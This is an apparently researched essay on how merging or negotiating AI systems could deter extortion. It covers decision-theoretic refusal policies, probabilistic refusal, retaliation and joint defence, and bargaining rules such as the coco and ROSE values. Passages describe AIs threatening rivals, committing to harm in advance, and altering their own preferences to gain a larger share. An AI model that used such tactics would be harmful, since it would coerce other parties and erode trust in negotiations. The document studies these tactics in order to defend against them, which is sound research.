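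Staying silent about these threats can also do harm, because AI developers can't protect their systems against a problem they don't know about, and a policy of refusing threats can only discourage threateners who have heard of it. For these reasons, the Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies. Its *Research* page lists 140 works from 2009 to 2026, though these cover all the subjects it studies.

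The shortage of published work comes partly from fear of encouraging threats, and partly from the fact that so few people work on s-risks that there would be little to read even if they published everything. Some of the caution is also about tone. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the group had helped write guidelines saying that people who focus on s-risks should discuss pessimistic views of the future with nuance, stress cooperation and uncertainty, and anticipate misunderstandings.

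According to the group's 2025 review, much of its research on when and how to intervene against s-risks remains non-public. The review describes this research mainly as support for the group's own projects and doesn't mention a danger in publishing it. Outsiders can check the public arguments for ranking threats so high, but they have to take some of the work behind the group's priorities on trust.

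## Deciding whether to refuse threats

An AI gains nothing by threatening a target that never gives in. Suppose that in the earlier example, where a threat moves the split from 0.50/0.50 to 0.79/0.21, the target always refuses and its rival knows this. The rival can get 0.50 by bargaining normally, or it can make the threat, carry it out and end up at −0.02. It has no reason to threaten, so the target keeps its 0.50 and never has to refuse a threat.

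Giving in can also hurt the target more than the demand itself does, because it invites further threats. A target can make giving in even worse for itself by publicly pledging never to do it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has pledged never to pay ransoms to terrorists.

If a rival makes the threat anyway, the target can give in and get 0.21, or refuse and get −0.60. Refusing seemed to have no downside in advance, but it now leaves the target 0.81 worse off than giving in. A rival that expects the target to reconsider at this point will not be deterred.

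### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Decision theorists disagree about what a rational agent should do here. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can predict the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the target to pay.

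An agent following causal decision theory, the standard account in philosophy, compares the effects each act would have from now on. The program is already running, so the agent pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer started the program because she could foresee this.

An agent following functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. The blackmailer predicts the agent by working out what that procedure would recommend, so if it recommended refusing, she would not have sent the blackmail letter. The agent therefore refuses even after receiving a letter, and a blackmailer who can predict this never sends one.

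Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, leads to the same refusal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains that an updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan for responding to anything it might observe, without taking into account what it has observed so far. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) illustrates this with a fair coin. If it lands heads, an agent is asked for $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

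In the merger, if the rival can predict the target's policy, then before the talks the expected value to the target is 0.50 if its policy is to refuse threats and 0.21 if its policy is to give in. An updateless target therefore chooses to refuse, and it still refuses after the rival threatens it, even though refusing then leaves it with −0.60.

Refusing can be the better policy even when predictions are imperfect. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 demanded. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent should pay. The error rate can be much higher in the merger example, because the target loses 0.29 by giving in and 1.10 if the threat is carried out (the 0.50 it would have had, plus the harm of 0.60). Refusal is the better policy there unless rivals would mistakenly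 threaten the target more than about 26% of the time.

Many philosophers are unconvinced. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the work for a journal that rejected it, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong. One objection is that someone who already has the blackmail letter can no longer avoid being blackmailed, so refusing to pay only raises their loss from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that refusing looks odd, but reply that agents who decide this way end up richer overall.

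Anyone designing a merger can leave much of this dispute open, because an agent that follows causal decision theory would also want to commit to refusing a threat if it could do so before the threat was made. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that such an agent can therefore do as well as an updateless one by making commitments. It has to anticipate the threat, however, whereas an updateless agent can decide to refuse after the threat is made. In both cases, the refusal deters the rival only if the rival knows about it before committing to the threat.

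### How often a target must refuse

A target may not need to refuse every time. Let *q* be the probability that it refuses, and suppose that carrying out the threat ends any chance of a merger. The threatener gets 0.79 if the target gives in and −0.02 if it refuses, compared with 0.50 if it makes no threat. The threat pays when

0.79(1 − *q*) − 0.02*q* > 0.50

which is when *q* is below 0.29/0.81, or about 36%. A target that refuses slightly more often than that gives its rival no reason to threaten.

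Now suppose the two sides can resume talks after the threatener carries out the threat, and merge at 50:50. The threatener then ends up with 0.48 if the target refuses, so it risks losing only 0.02 for a chance to gain 0.29. On average, the threatener gains from making the threat unless the target refuses more than 0.29/0.31 of the time, or about 94%.

If *g* is the threatener's gain when the target gives in, the two thresholds are *g*/(*g* + 0.5 + *c*) and *g*/(*g* + *c*). The table lists them for some of the threats considered earlier.

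| Harm to target (*h*) | Cost to threatener (*c*) | Refusal needed if execution ends the merger | Refusal needed if they can still merge at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 36% | 94% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 16% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 24% | 45% |
| 1.02 | 0.02 | 49% | 96% |

When *c* is high, having to carry out the threat is a deterrent in itself, but when *c* is low, almost all of the deterrence comes from losing the merger. Reducing *c* from 0.02 to 0.002 in the first row barely changes the first threshold, which rises to 37%, but raises the second to over 99%. Threats with a low *c* therefore stay attractive unless whoever carries one out forfeits the deal. This makes it dangerous for a merger proposal to let the parties return to the original terms after someone carries out a threat, however fair those terms are.

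However, forfeiture is hard to keep to. Once the harm is done, both sides would still gain 0.50 by merging, so the target has to commit in advance to refusing the merger. This commitment isn't extortion in the sense used earlier, because refusing only leaves the rival with what it would have had without a deal.

A target could also agree to merge after the threatener carries out the threat, but on worse terms for the threatener. If the target refuses 75% of the time, it can deter the threat by offering the threatener no more than 42% of the resources in that later merger. The target would then end up at −0.02 after a refusal instead of −0.60. But it would have to be sure that the threatener couldn't make the same threat again in the second round of talks.

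### Refusing at a chosen probability

Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* suggests a general rule for choosing the probability. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the second player considers $5 each to be fair. A second player who accepts every offer gives the first a reason to offer only $1. But if the second player refuses everything below $5, two players who disagree only about whether the fair amount is $5 or $4.99 could end up with nothing.

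Yudkowsky's answer is to accept a low offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the second player accepts with a probability of about 83%. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so it would do better to offer an equal split. The second player refuses more often when the offer is more unfair, but a small disagreement about fairness seldom ruins the deal, since the second player can accept an offer of $4.80 about 96% of the time.

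People behave a little like this. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, players accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 27% of $2 offers, so proposers earned most by offering $5. Players accept $2 much more often when they know that the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. They seem to refuse low offers more because the proposer chose to offer so little than because the amount is small.

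In the merger, a target following the rule keeps its rival's average payoff just under 0.50. It does this by refusing at the thresholds already calculated, which means about 37% of the time if carrying out the threat ends the merger. This policy does better than full refusal when a rival makes the threat anyway. The table shows the target's average payoff under each policy.

| Target's policy | Rival that threatens only if it expects to gain | Rival that threatens regardless |
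|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Refuse 37% of the time | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| Refuse 60% of the time | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| Always refuse | 0.50 | −0.60 |

If one rival in ten threatens regardless of the target's policy, always refusing is worth 0.39 on average and refusing 37% of the time is worth 0.44. Always refusing does worse than always giving in once more than 26% of rivals are of this kind, while refusing 37% of the time does worse only once more than 49% are.

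The milder policy also leads to fewer threats being carried out. This advantage largely disappears if the parties can still merge at 50:50 after a threat is carried out, because the target then has to refuse 94% of the time. Against a rival that threatens regardless, the target would do about as well on average (−0.08) but would suffer the harm more than twice as often.

Always refusing or always giving in works badly, for example when the demand is small. Suppose the threatener asks for only an extra 0.01 and threatens the same harm of 0.60. Refusing risks a loss of 1.10 to save 0.01, and many targets would give in. But the threatener also has little to gain, so if carrying out the threat ends the merger, refusing about 2% of the time is enough to deter it.

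The rule has practical drawbacks. To set the probability, the target needs to know the threatener's gains and losses, but the threatener has an incentive to understate its gains and overstate its losses. The target also needs a random draw that the threatener can check and neither side can influence. Otherwise the target could announce a 37% chance of refusing, then give in every time and claim that the draw required it.

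### Threateners who doubt the refusal

A target may say it always refuses threats, but its rival may think there is some chance that it would give in. If carrying out the threat ends the merger, making the threat benefits the rival only when it puts this chance above 64%. If the parties can still merge at 50:50 afterwards, a chance of about 6% is enough. Forfeiting the merger therefore helps deter even a rival that doubts the target will refuse.

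A target that refuses only just often enough to deter threats has almost no protection against a threatener that doubts its commitment. If the target has bound itself to refuse 37% of the time, a threatener that thinks there is a 4% chance it is bluffing will find the threat worthwhile. Refusing 60% of the time deters threateners that put the chance of a bluff as high as 40%, but it leaves the target worse off against a rival that threatens regardless. How large a margin to leave depends on whether the target is more worried about disbelief or about rivals that can't be deterred.

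Better prediction doesn't necessarily help the target. If both agents can read each other's code perfectly, the threatener might see that the target will refuse and leave it alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers it just as plausible that the target will see that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat and give in. If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may even have the advantage, because it can make a commitment that its rival will see and have to take into account.

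### Threateners who commit regardless

The argument for refusal assumes that the threatener responds to the target's policy. But the threatener can use the same reasoning to justify making threats regardless of the target's policy. If it is known to do this, a target that responds to the threatener's policy does best to give in. Clifton notes that the simple threat game has two stable outcomes: the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in, or the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse.

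Functional and updateless decision theory can help an agent extort others as well as resist extortion. In Yudkowsky's analysis of the ultimatum game, an agent that uses either theory to choose its policy can refuse any offer below $9 out of $10. A proposer that follows causal decision theory and can predict this offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. When both players reason like the first agent, each wants its own demand to come first in the other's reasoning, and Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution.

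DiGiovanni concludes that demanding a fair share and refusing less solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts this policy, or if rivals choose their policies in response to it. The target has made its own policy independent of its rival's to avoid being exploited, so it can't be sure that its rival hasn't done the same. If two updateless agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken, in which each driver has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

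In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. A driver does better by going straight if the other is less than 10% likely to go straight. Each driver can describe going straight as a refusal to be bullied, and the payoffs are the same for both, so there is no way to tell from the game which of them is making the threat.

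Knowing who committed first, as in the commitment races discussed earlier, isn't enough to decide whether to refuse a threat. A driver who always swerves for people who have thrown out their steering wheels gives everyone a reason to throw theirs out, but one who never swerves for them will crash into anyone who did so before learning of this policy. An updateless agent would ignore who committed first if the earlier commitment was made to influence it, so it might crash into a rival that regarded being first as decisive.

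Yudkowsky suggests treating a device as you would treat its designer. If somebody built a robot to stubbornly refuse anything below $9, the proposer should offer it $9 no more than about 55% of the time. A field wasn't designed to extract a concession, so it would make no sense to refuse its harvest because the yield was unfairly low. A superintelligent threatener would therefore want its commitment to look like a natural feature of its values. Anyone checking a merger would need to know what each AI's unusual preferences are and where they came from.

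### Disputes over what counts as a threat

Refusing threats can go wrong even if neither AI intends extortion, because two AIs that disagree about the default can each see the other as the threatener.

In the earlier dispute between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, Nash's rule gives the paperclip AI 50 units if guarded borders are the default and 56 if war is. Suppose the paperclip AI sincerely believes that war is the default and asks for 56, while the thumbtack AI regards anything above 50 as extortion. Suppose also that a refusal leads to war, which would leave the paperclip AI with 36. The thumbtack AI then has to refuse slightly more than 30% of the time to hold the paperclip AI's average to 50. Each time it refused, the two AIs would go to war over a difference of 6 units, and the thumbtack AI would get about 38 units on average, compared with 44 if it had always agreed.

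They could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what would happen if the talks failed. If the agreed fallback were guarded borders, the thumbtack AI would lose nothing by refusing, since it would keep 45 units instead of the 44 on offer.

Another of Yudkowsky's ideas, which DiGiovanni discusses, avoids random refusals. Each side first proposes the deal it considers fair, then makes a series of concessions. Each concession gives the conceding side less, but also gives the other side slightly less than it would have got from that first proposal. The two sides eventually meet at an outcome that wastes something but is better than conflict, and neither can gain by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

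DiGiovanni objects that an AI might decline the procedure. Suppose a misaligned AI is confident that its rival would otherwise back down. If the AI accepts the procedure, its rival knows that the worst kind of conflict is no longer possible, so it may demand more. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which may be harder than proving what it will do now.

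A policy of refusal also leaves the rival worse off than a policy of giving in would. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a drawback of committing never to yield. A rival that would lose from such a commitment has a reason to hide from it, obstruct it or commit first.

### Retaliation and joint defence

A target can also deter threats by making the threatener lose more if it carries them out. Suppose the target commits to retaliating against an executed threat by destroying resources worth 0.30 to the threatener, at a loss of 0.10 to itself. If the two sides would still merge at 50:50 afterwards and the demand stays the same, the target has to refuse about 48% of the time instead of 94%. Forfeiting the merger lowers this further, to 36%, but the target loses 0.50.

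Retaliation thus protects the target with less sacrifice when the target can do much more damage than it suffers. The target could also punish its rival for making a threat, whether or not the rival carries it out. This would help even when the target would have given in to the threat.

A target that can retaliate by destroying its rival's resources could also use that power to demand a larger share for itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that a rival may be unable to tell preparations for retaliation from preparations for extortion, and that a readiness to retaliate can escalate a conflict. Walking away from a merger requires no weapons and can't be used for extortion, so it is the safer commitment for two AIs that don't trust each other.

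With more than two AIs, others can impose the penalty. Suppose nine other AIs each have a deal with the threatener that is worth 0.05 to it, and all agree to cancel their deals if it carries out a threat. The threatener would then lose 0.45 by carrying one out, nearly as much as it would lose if the merger were cancelled. The target would have to refuse about 38% of the time, even if the target itself would still merge at 50:50. If only four of the nine keep their promise, the target would have to refuse 57% of the time.

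Each of the nine also loses its own deal and would rather leave the punishment to the others. The essay compares such measures to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. AIs that don't know if they will be threateners or targets have a reason to support a general rule against extortion. That support may disappear when an AI becomes confident that it will only be a threatener. A joint defence is therefore easier to set up before the AIs know how strong they will be and whose values take the fewest resources to threaten.

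Several threateners might also target the same AI. It couldn't satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. But facing several threateners also makes a general policy of refusal more attractive, and the essay tentatively suggests that competing threats of this kind wouldn't work well.

### Whether superintelligences would solve the problem themselves

According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be intelligent enough to avoid commitment races and reach agreements that waste nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that computer programs are often easier to copy and predict than human brains. If others can predict an agent's behaviour, they may recognise that it refuses threats.

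Soto replies that greater intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty. Any sufficiently capable AI can beat a human at Go, but beating a copy of itself doesn't become easier as it improves. Bargaining may be like playing against a copy, because the same advances that help two superintelligences coordinate also help each of them find ways to get a little more. Their ability to coordinate might still improve faster than their ability to exploit each other, but that needs a separate argument.

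Soto's main concern is that updateless agents have to decide which information to let influence their choices, including information about a rival's commitments. The best decision depends on what an agent believes about others, and two agents that start with different beliefs may make incompatible choices.

In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of learning. He argued that such an agent can learn anything safely because it responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to choose those responses and may have poor beliefs. Soto thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on the same approach and easily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

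DiGiovanni takes a position between the two, arguing that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. But DiGiovanni considers the usual arguments for this overconfident. An AI could become powerful enough to enter a dangerous negotiation before it is good at negotiating. AIs that learned to bargain against different opponents might also have learned different methods, even if they all endorse the same decision theory.

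Training may not favour refusal either. DiGiovanni notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an AI by rewarding successful actions, produce behaviour similar to what causal decision theory recommends. Clifton adds that people may control how some AIs bargain, and that other AIs may pick up human habits in training. Humans often refuse unfair offers, so those habits might help an AI resist crude threats. This is weaker evidence that the habits would help against a superintelligence that can study its target and choose the demand the target is most likely to accept.

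The optimistic view is most convincing for AIs that have had time to study the problem and inspect each other before committing to anything. It is much less convincing for the first AIs able to make binding threats. Soto suggests watching for early AIs that are about to make naive commitments, and making sure they first learn things about bargaining that are very unlikely to weaken their position.

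## Choosing a bargaining rule that rewards threats less

An AI that refuses unfair demands needs a way to decide what is fair. Nash's rule and the coco value are poor choices for this because both give a party more when it becomes better at hurting the other. If two AIs used a rule that ignored this ability, neither would gain by preparing threats. None of the rules proposed so far ignores every kind of threat, but some reward threats much less than the coco value does.

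### Why an extra option can lower a party's share

Kalai and Kalai show that only the coco value meets all five of their conditions. First, the players must get the largest total available. Second, a player who does better than the other in every outcome must end up with more. Third, adding $100 to one player's payoff in every outcome must raise that player's value by $100. Fourth, adding an option that only repeats a random mix of existing options must change nothing. Fifth, gaining an option must never lower a player's value. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* rejects the fifth condition.

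Suppose the first driver's car in the earlier game of Chicken was built without a steering wheel. The second driver does best by swerving, which gives the first driver 1 and the second −1. If the first car had a wheel, the drivers would be in the same position and a fair rule would give each of them 0. Being able to swerve therefore lowers the first driver's payoff by 1.

The coco value gives both drivers 0 whether or not the first driver has a steering wheel. Without one, the first driver has to pay the second 1 to swerve, because the second could threaten a crash that would hurt both equally. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that their condition fails when players can't make binding agreements, and they defend it only for cooperative games.

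Dropping the condition brings back the problem of drivers who throw out their steering wheels. If a rule gives more to a driver who can't swerve, the amount must therefore depend on why the driver can't swerve.

Dropping this condition alone isn't enough to avoid the coco value either, because Kohlberg and Neyman derive the same value for two players from a different set of conditions. One of these is that everyone gets the same amount if no group can guarantee itself a higher total than everyone else combined. This builds relative advantage into the rule, so a rule that rewards threats less will generally have to drop it too.

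### Letting each side act in its own interest if talks fail

One can calculate the coco value by splitting the gains from agreement equally, starting from a disagreement point at which each side tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. In Chicken, that point is a crash, which neither driver wants. Each would go straight only to get better terms.

Diffractor's first alternative keeps the equal split but changes the disagreement point to a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives an instruction based on a shared random signal, and neither can gain by disobeying if the other obeys. For example, a coin toss could decide which driver swerves. The driver told to swerve loses 1 but would lose 10 by going straight, and the driver told to go straight gains 1 but would get 0 by swerving. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices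 are independent. Computers can find correlated equilibria much more easily than Nash equilibria, and any random mix of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

In one example game, only Bob acts, and Alice can only pay him. Bob can take 40 for himself and leave Alice with 0, or take 30 and leave her with 50. If talks failed, Bob would take the 40. A deal raises the total from 40 to 80, and splitting the gain equally gives Bob 60 and Alice 20. The coco value gives the same result.

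Now suppose Bob gains a third option that gives him 39 and Alice −1,000. He wouldn't use it if talks failed, because he would lose 1 by doing so. The correlated equilibrium and the shares of 60 and 20 therefore don't change. But the coco value now gives Bob 559.5 and Alice −479.5.

This protection depends on Bob preferring not to do the harm. If the third option gave him 40, his two best options would be equally good for him, and both would be equilibria. The rule would then allow any result from 60 for Bob and 20 for Alice to 560 for Bob and −480 for Alice. The game of Chicken has the same problem, because its equilibria range from one driver always swerving to the other always swerving. Diffractor had no principled way to choose among these equilibria. A commenter suggested bargaining over the disagreement point first, in the hope that each round would narrow the range.

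With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a group would get by itself. If one of three AIs leaves the talks, the other two might cooperate or act separately, and the first AI's prospects could be very different depending on which they do. The proposal doesn't specify which case to assume.

Another commenter on the post objected that AIs would have a reason to change their preferences before the talks. If Bob came to enjoy the harm slightly, so that the third option was worth 41 to him, he would use it if talks failed, and his share would rise from 60 to 560.5. The commenter didn't consider this a strong objection, since AIs may have reasons to misstate their preferences under the rule anyway. The objection is more serious for AIs that can rewrite their own goals, because a tiny change could win them almost as much as an open threat would.

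The commenter's main objection drew on updateless and functional decision theory. Diffractor argues that a threat isn't credible if a party makes it only because it expects the other to give in. But an updateless agent can decide in advance to go straight if talks fail and won't reconsider when they do, so the crash at the coco value's disagreement point could really happen. A correlated equilibrium describes what the agents would do if they chose again after the failure, so two updateless AIs would have to agree to use it as a convention.

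### The ROSE value when one side can only pay

In 2022 Diffractor proposed another rule, the ROSE value. In games where only Bob acts and Alice can only pay, Bob gets the most he could get without her help, and Alice gets the rest of the largest possible total:

Bob's share = max(*U*_Bob)

Alice's share = max(*U*_Bob + *U*_Alice) − max(*U*_Bob)

Bob can get 40 without help and the largest total is 80, so each gets 40. Bob chooses the option that gives him 30 and Alice 50, and she pays him 10, plus a token amount to make him prefer it. The table compares the three rules when Bob gains one more option.

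| Bob's extra option | Coco value (Bob, Alice) | Equal split from a correlated equilibrium | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 20 | 60, 20 | 40, 40 |
| Bob 39, Alice −1,000 | 559.5, −479.5 | 60, 20 | 40, 40 |
| Bob 40, Alice −1,000 | 560, −480 | Anything from 60, 20 to 560, −480 | 40, 40 |
| Bob 41, Alice −1,000 | 560.5, −480.5 | 560.5, −480.5 | 41, 39 |

Under the ROSE value, the harmful option affects the result only if Bob actually prefers it, and then Alice compensates him only for what he gives up by not using it. A small change in his preferences therefore changes the result only slightly.

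Diffractor derives this rule by changing Bob's options one step at a time. In the first game, Bob can either press a button that gives him and Alice 40 each or choose the option that gives him 30 and Alice 50. Bob can secure 40, Alice is sure of at least 40, and the total can't exceed 80, so each must get 40.

Next, we give Bob the power to destroy any amount of his own or Alice's utility at no cost. A rule that resists threats must produce the same outcome with or without this power. Then we add an option that gives Bob 40 and Alice 0. Bob could already produce that result by pressing the button and destroying Alice's 40, so adding it doesn't change the outcome. Finally, we take away the button and the power to destroy. Losing options can't help Bob, so he gets at most 40. But he can still secure 40 by himself, so he gets exactly 40, and Alice gets the other 40.

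The last step relies on the condition that Diffractor rejects in general. Here the condition applies only to Bob, and Alice can't do anything except pay, so a new option can't lead her to demand more from him.

The result can still seem unfair to Bob, since Alice gets the whole gain from the deal. Suppose Bob is a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, she pays him a cent, however much she wants the bread. If they had bargained before he bought $1 of ingredients, she would have paid him $1.01. Two AIs using this rule should therefore agree on terms before either spends resources on something only the other needs.

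### Taking turns at the initiative

When both sides can act, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value averages the results of two games, with a different side having the initiative in each. The side with the initiative commits to an action, assuming that the other side will respond in its own interest, and pays the other side just enough to respond more helpfully. The other side can then propose the best joint plan, as long as the side with the initiative gets what it could already have secured.

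The two hot-dog vendors can each set up at the beach or the airport. If the first vendor has the initiative, it commits to the beach. Without a payment, the second would also go there and earn $100. Their combined earnings are $280 higher if the second goes to the airport, where it earns $80, so the first pays it $20 to go there and keeps $580.

If the second vendor has the initiative, it commits to the beach. The first would follow, because it would earn $300 there and only $240 at the airport. The second would earn $200 if the first went to the airport, so it could pay the first $60 to go there and keep $140. The first then proposes the best plan, in which it takes the beach and the second takes the airport, for a total of $680. It gives the second $140 and keeps $540. Averaging the two games gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the coco value.

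Suppose the second vendor now has a free button that makes the first lose $1,000 wherever it sets up. Pressing the button would reduce both the first vendor's best-response payoff and the total by $1,000, so the amount the second can extract would stay the same, as would the shares. Under the coco value, the second vendor would gain an extra $500 from having the button.

For more than two parties, Diffractor averages over every order in which the parties could take the initiative. An earlier version of the rule treated groups as single players and sometimes gave a party less than it could secure alone, which would have given that party a reason to leave. The final version avoids this problem.

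### From payments to merged weights

Two merging AIs may have no money to pay each other, so they need an exchange rate between their utilities. They can get one from any deal on the Pareto frontier by using as prices the weights on their utilities that would make the successor choose that deal. They can then calculate the ROSE value at those prices and convert it back into utilities. If the result is the deal they started with, that deal is a solution.

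In a simple bargaining problem, each side's maximum is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. At the solution, both sides fall short of their maximums by the same amount, measured at the prices. On a straight frontier, the solution is the average of the two sides' best deals.

The earlier threat moved the split from 0.50/0.50 to 0.79/0.21, but under the ROSE value the split stays at 0.50/0.50. Without the threat, both AIs would get 0 if the talks failed, so each could already ask for everything. The threat makes failure worse for the target, but the threatener still can't ask for more than everything. The weights also stay at 50:50 on the curved frontier, where a threat to harm the target by 0.5 had raised the weight on the threatener's goal to 58%.

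The disagreement point still matters when it limits what a side can ask for. With guarded borders, the target has 45 units to fall back on, so the paperclip AI can't ask for more than 55. If the paperclip AI threatens to divert 5 units to causing disvalue, at 11 units of harm each, the target would end up at −10 without a deal. The paperclip AI could then ask for all 100 units. The target could ask for at most 60, because the paperclip AI would still have 40 without a deal. Averaging the two resulting splits gives the paperclip AI 70 units and the target 30.

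Under Nash's rule, this threat gets the paperclip AI 75 units, compared with 70 under the ROSE solution. If each diverted unit causes 21 units of harm, the paperclip AI gets all 100 units under Nash's rule but still 70 under ROSE. Under ROSE, the threatener gains by taking away the target's 45-unit fallback, and any further harm gains it nothing. An AI that fears suffering is therefore no easier to exploit than one that cares only about thumbtacks. To remove the threatener's remaining gain of 20 units, the two AIs would need to fix guarded borders as the disagreement point, whatever either side threatens.

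### Where the ROSE value still rewards threats

Diffractor's proof of threat resistance covers only harm that the threatener can inflict without losing anything and can add to any outcome. But threats in a merger are usually conditional, meaning the harm follows only if the target refuses.

Suppose Alice can follow her own plan, which gives her 100 and Bob 0, or Bob's plan, which gives her 20 and him 60. Without threats, both the ROSE value and the coco value give Alice 100 and Bob 0. Now suppose Bob gains the option to harm Alice if she follows her own plan, leaving her at −900, while his plan is unaffected. When Bob has the initiative, he can use this threat to get 60. When Alice has the initiative, she commits to her own plan, and Bob gains nothing by harming her. The ROSE value averages these two cases, giving Bob 30 and Alice 70, while the coco value would give Bob 70 and Alice 30.

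If Bob's plan were worth only 10 to him, the same threat would get him 5 under the ROSE value and 45 under the coco value. Threats still work under the ROSE value, but the reward is proportional to what the threatener would gain if the target gave in, so Bob couldn't increase his share by making the harm ten times worse.

Under the ROSE value, Bob gains by committing himself to the harm, so that Alice's own plan would leave her at −900 whatever happens. Bob then has only one action, and Alice can get at most 20 by herself. The largest remaining total is 80, and the ROSE value gives Bob 60 of it, twice what he got when he was free to hold back. The same commitment would reduce his share under the coco value from 70 to 60, because a player never gains by losing an option under that rule. Anyone using the ROSE value in a merger should therefore calculate it from the options each AI had before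 it made any commitments.

A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions. Suppose two AIs would get nothing without a deal and have three batches of matter. The first can make 60 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks, the second can make 30 of either, and the third can make 10 paperclips or 60 thumbtacks. The first batch should go to paperclips and the third to thumbtacks, but all of the following deals are ROSE solutions:

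| Use of the second batch | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| All thumbtacks | 60 | 90 |
| Half of each | 75 | 75 |
| All paperclips | 90 | 60 |

Nash's rule would pick the middle deal. The ROSE value leaves the AIs to bargain over the second batch, although each deal is better for both than tossing a coin to decide who gets everything. Diffractor suggests that the AIs bargain over which solution to use and guarantee each other at least the worst result still under discussion, so that each round would leave less to argue about. Diffractor expects the process to converge quickly but has not proved this.

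No one has also proved that every game without payments has a ROSE solution. Diffractor's general existence proof doesn't cover ROSE, because it requires that a party whose utility carries almost no weight can still gain something by helping others. Under the ROSE value, the others give that party only what they must to get its help, and this amount shrinks to zero along with the weight.

After a first attempt failed, Diffractor later reported finding another rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats. The new rule still needed a lot of work.

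### Treating threats as limits

The economics paper *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) takes a different approach. It starts from Nash's rule but subtracts from each party's utility only what that party gets while nobody acts. The resulting rule excludes any deal that gives a party less than it could get by leaving, but otherwise ignores the threat to leave.

In the earlier dispute over the default, treating war as the disagreement point gave the paperclip AI 56 units. If guarded borders are the disagreement point and war only sets the minimum each AI will accept, the split is 50/50, because the paperclip AI would rather have 50 than fight for 36. If it were strong enough to expect 52 from a war that left its rival with 8, this rule would give it 52, whereas treating war as the disagreement point would give it 72.

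Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), whom Ray and Vohra quote, argued for this approach and supported it with experiments. They reasoned that a threat to leave is credible only if the party would do better by leaving, so it shouldn't affect a deal that already gives the party more than it could get elsewhere.

Ray and Vohra derive their rule from Nash's conditions and a new one about choosing between two deals. The new condition requires that if the rule picks the first deal when threats are present, there is some way to scale up both deals, without changing the threats, so that the rule still picks the first. Scaling up the deals has the same effect as shrinking the threats. Repeating this step leads to a case with no threats, where the rule must still pick the first deal. Threats can therefore rule deals out, but they can't change how the rule ranks the remaining deals.

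The conditions guarantee this result only for groups of two or more parties that might leave together. For a single party, the treatment they allow depends on whether doing nothing differs from leaving. If the two are the same, the rule has to subtract the party's payoff from that outcome, as Nash's does. Two merging AIs would therefore have to agree that war counts as leaving and guarded borders count as doing nothing, which they may dispute.

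In their model, a threat is only what a party or group would get for itself by leaving, not the harm it would do to others. The idea could be extended to cover harm. Harm that would start only after the talks broke down would lower the minimum the target would accept, but it would not change a 50/50 split. However, a threatener could get around this by starting the harm during the talks, when it would count as part of what each side gets while nobody has left.

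With three AIs, the choice of rule also affects how much the weakest gets. Suppose all three can produce 100 units together, the first two can produce 80 without the third, and no other group can produce anything. One established solution that takes account of outside options gives the first two 45 each and the third 10. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) treats outside options only as minimums that the division must meet, and would give 40, 40 and 20. Ray and Vohra require the pair to divide its 80 units by the same rule, so the pair can credibly threaten only to leave and take 40 each. Giving 40 to either member is enough to keep the pair from leaving, and the other member and the third AI then get 30 each.

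The revised version of *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) allows one group's actions to affect others. In one example, three countries can cooperate to reduce pollution, but each would rather leave and benefit while the other two keep cooperating. The amounts that each could get by leaving alone add up to about 1% more than the three can produce together, so no division keeps all three in. Three AIs could similarly fail to merge even if a full merger would produce the most.

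Another paper, *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), models harm directly by giving each group a separate set of threats it can impose on everyone outside the group. This brings the model closer to bargaining between two AIs, but defining what threats can do doesn't determine how much a fair rule should reward them.

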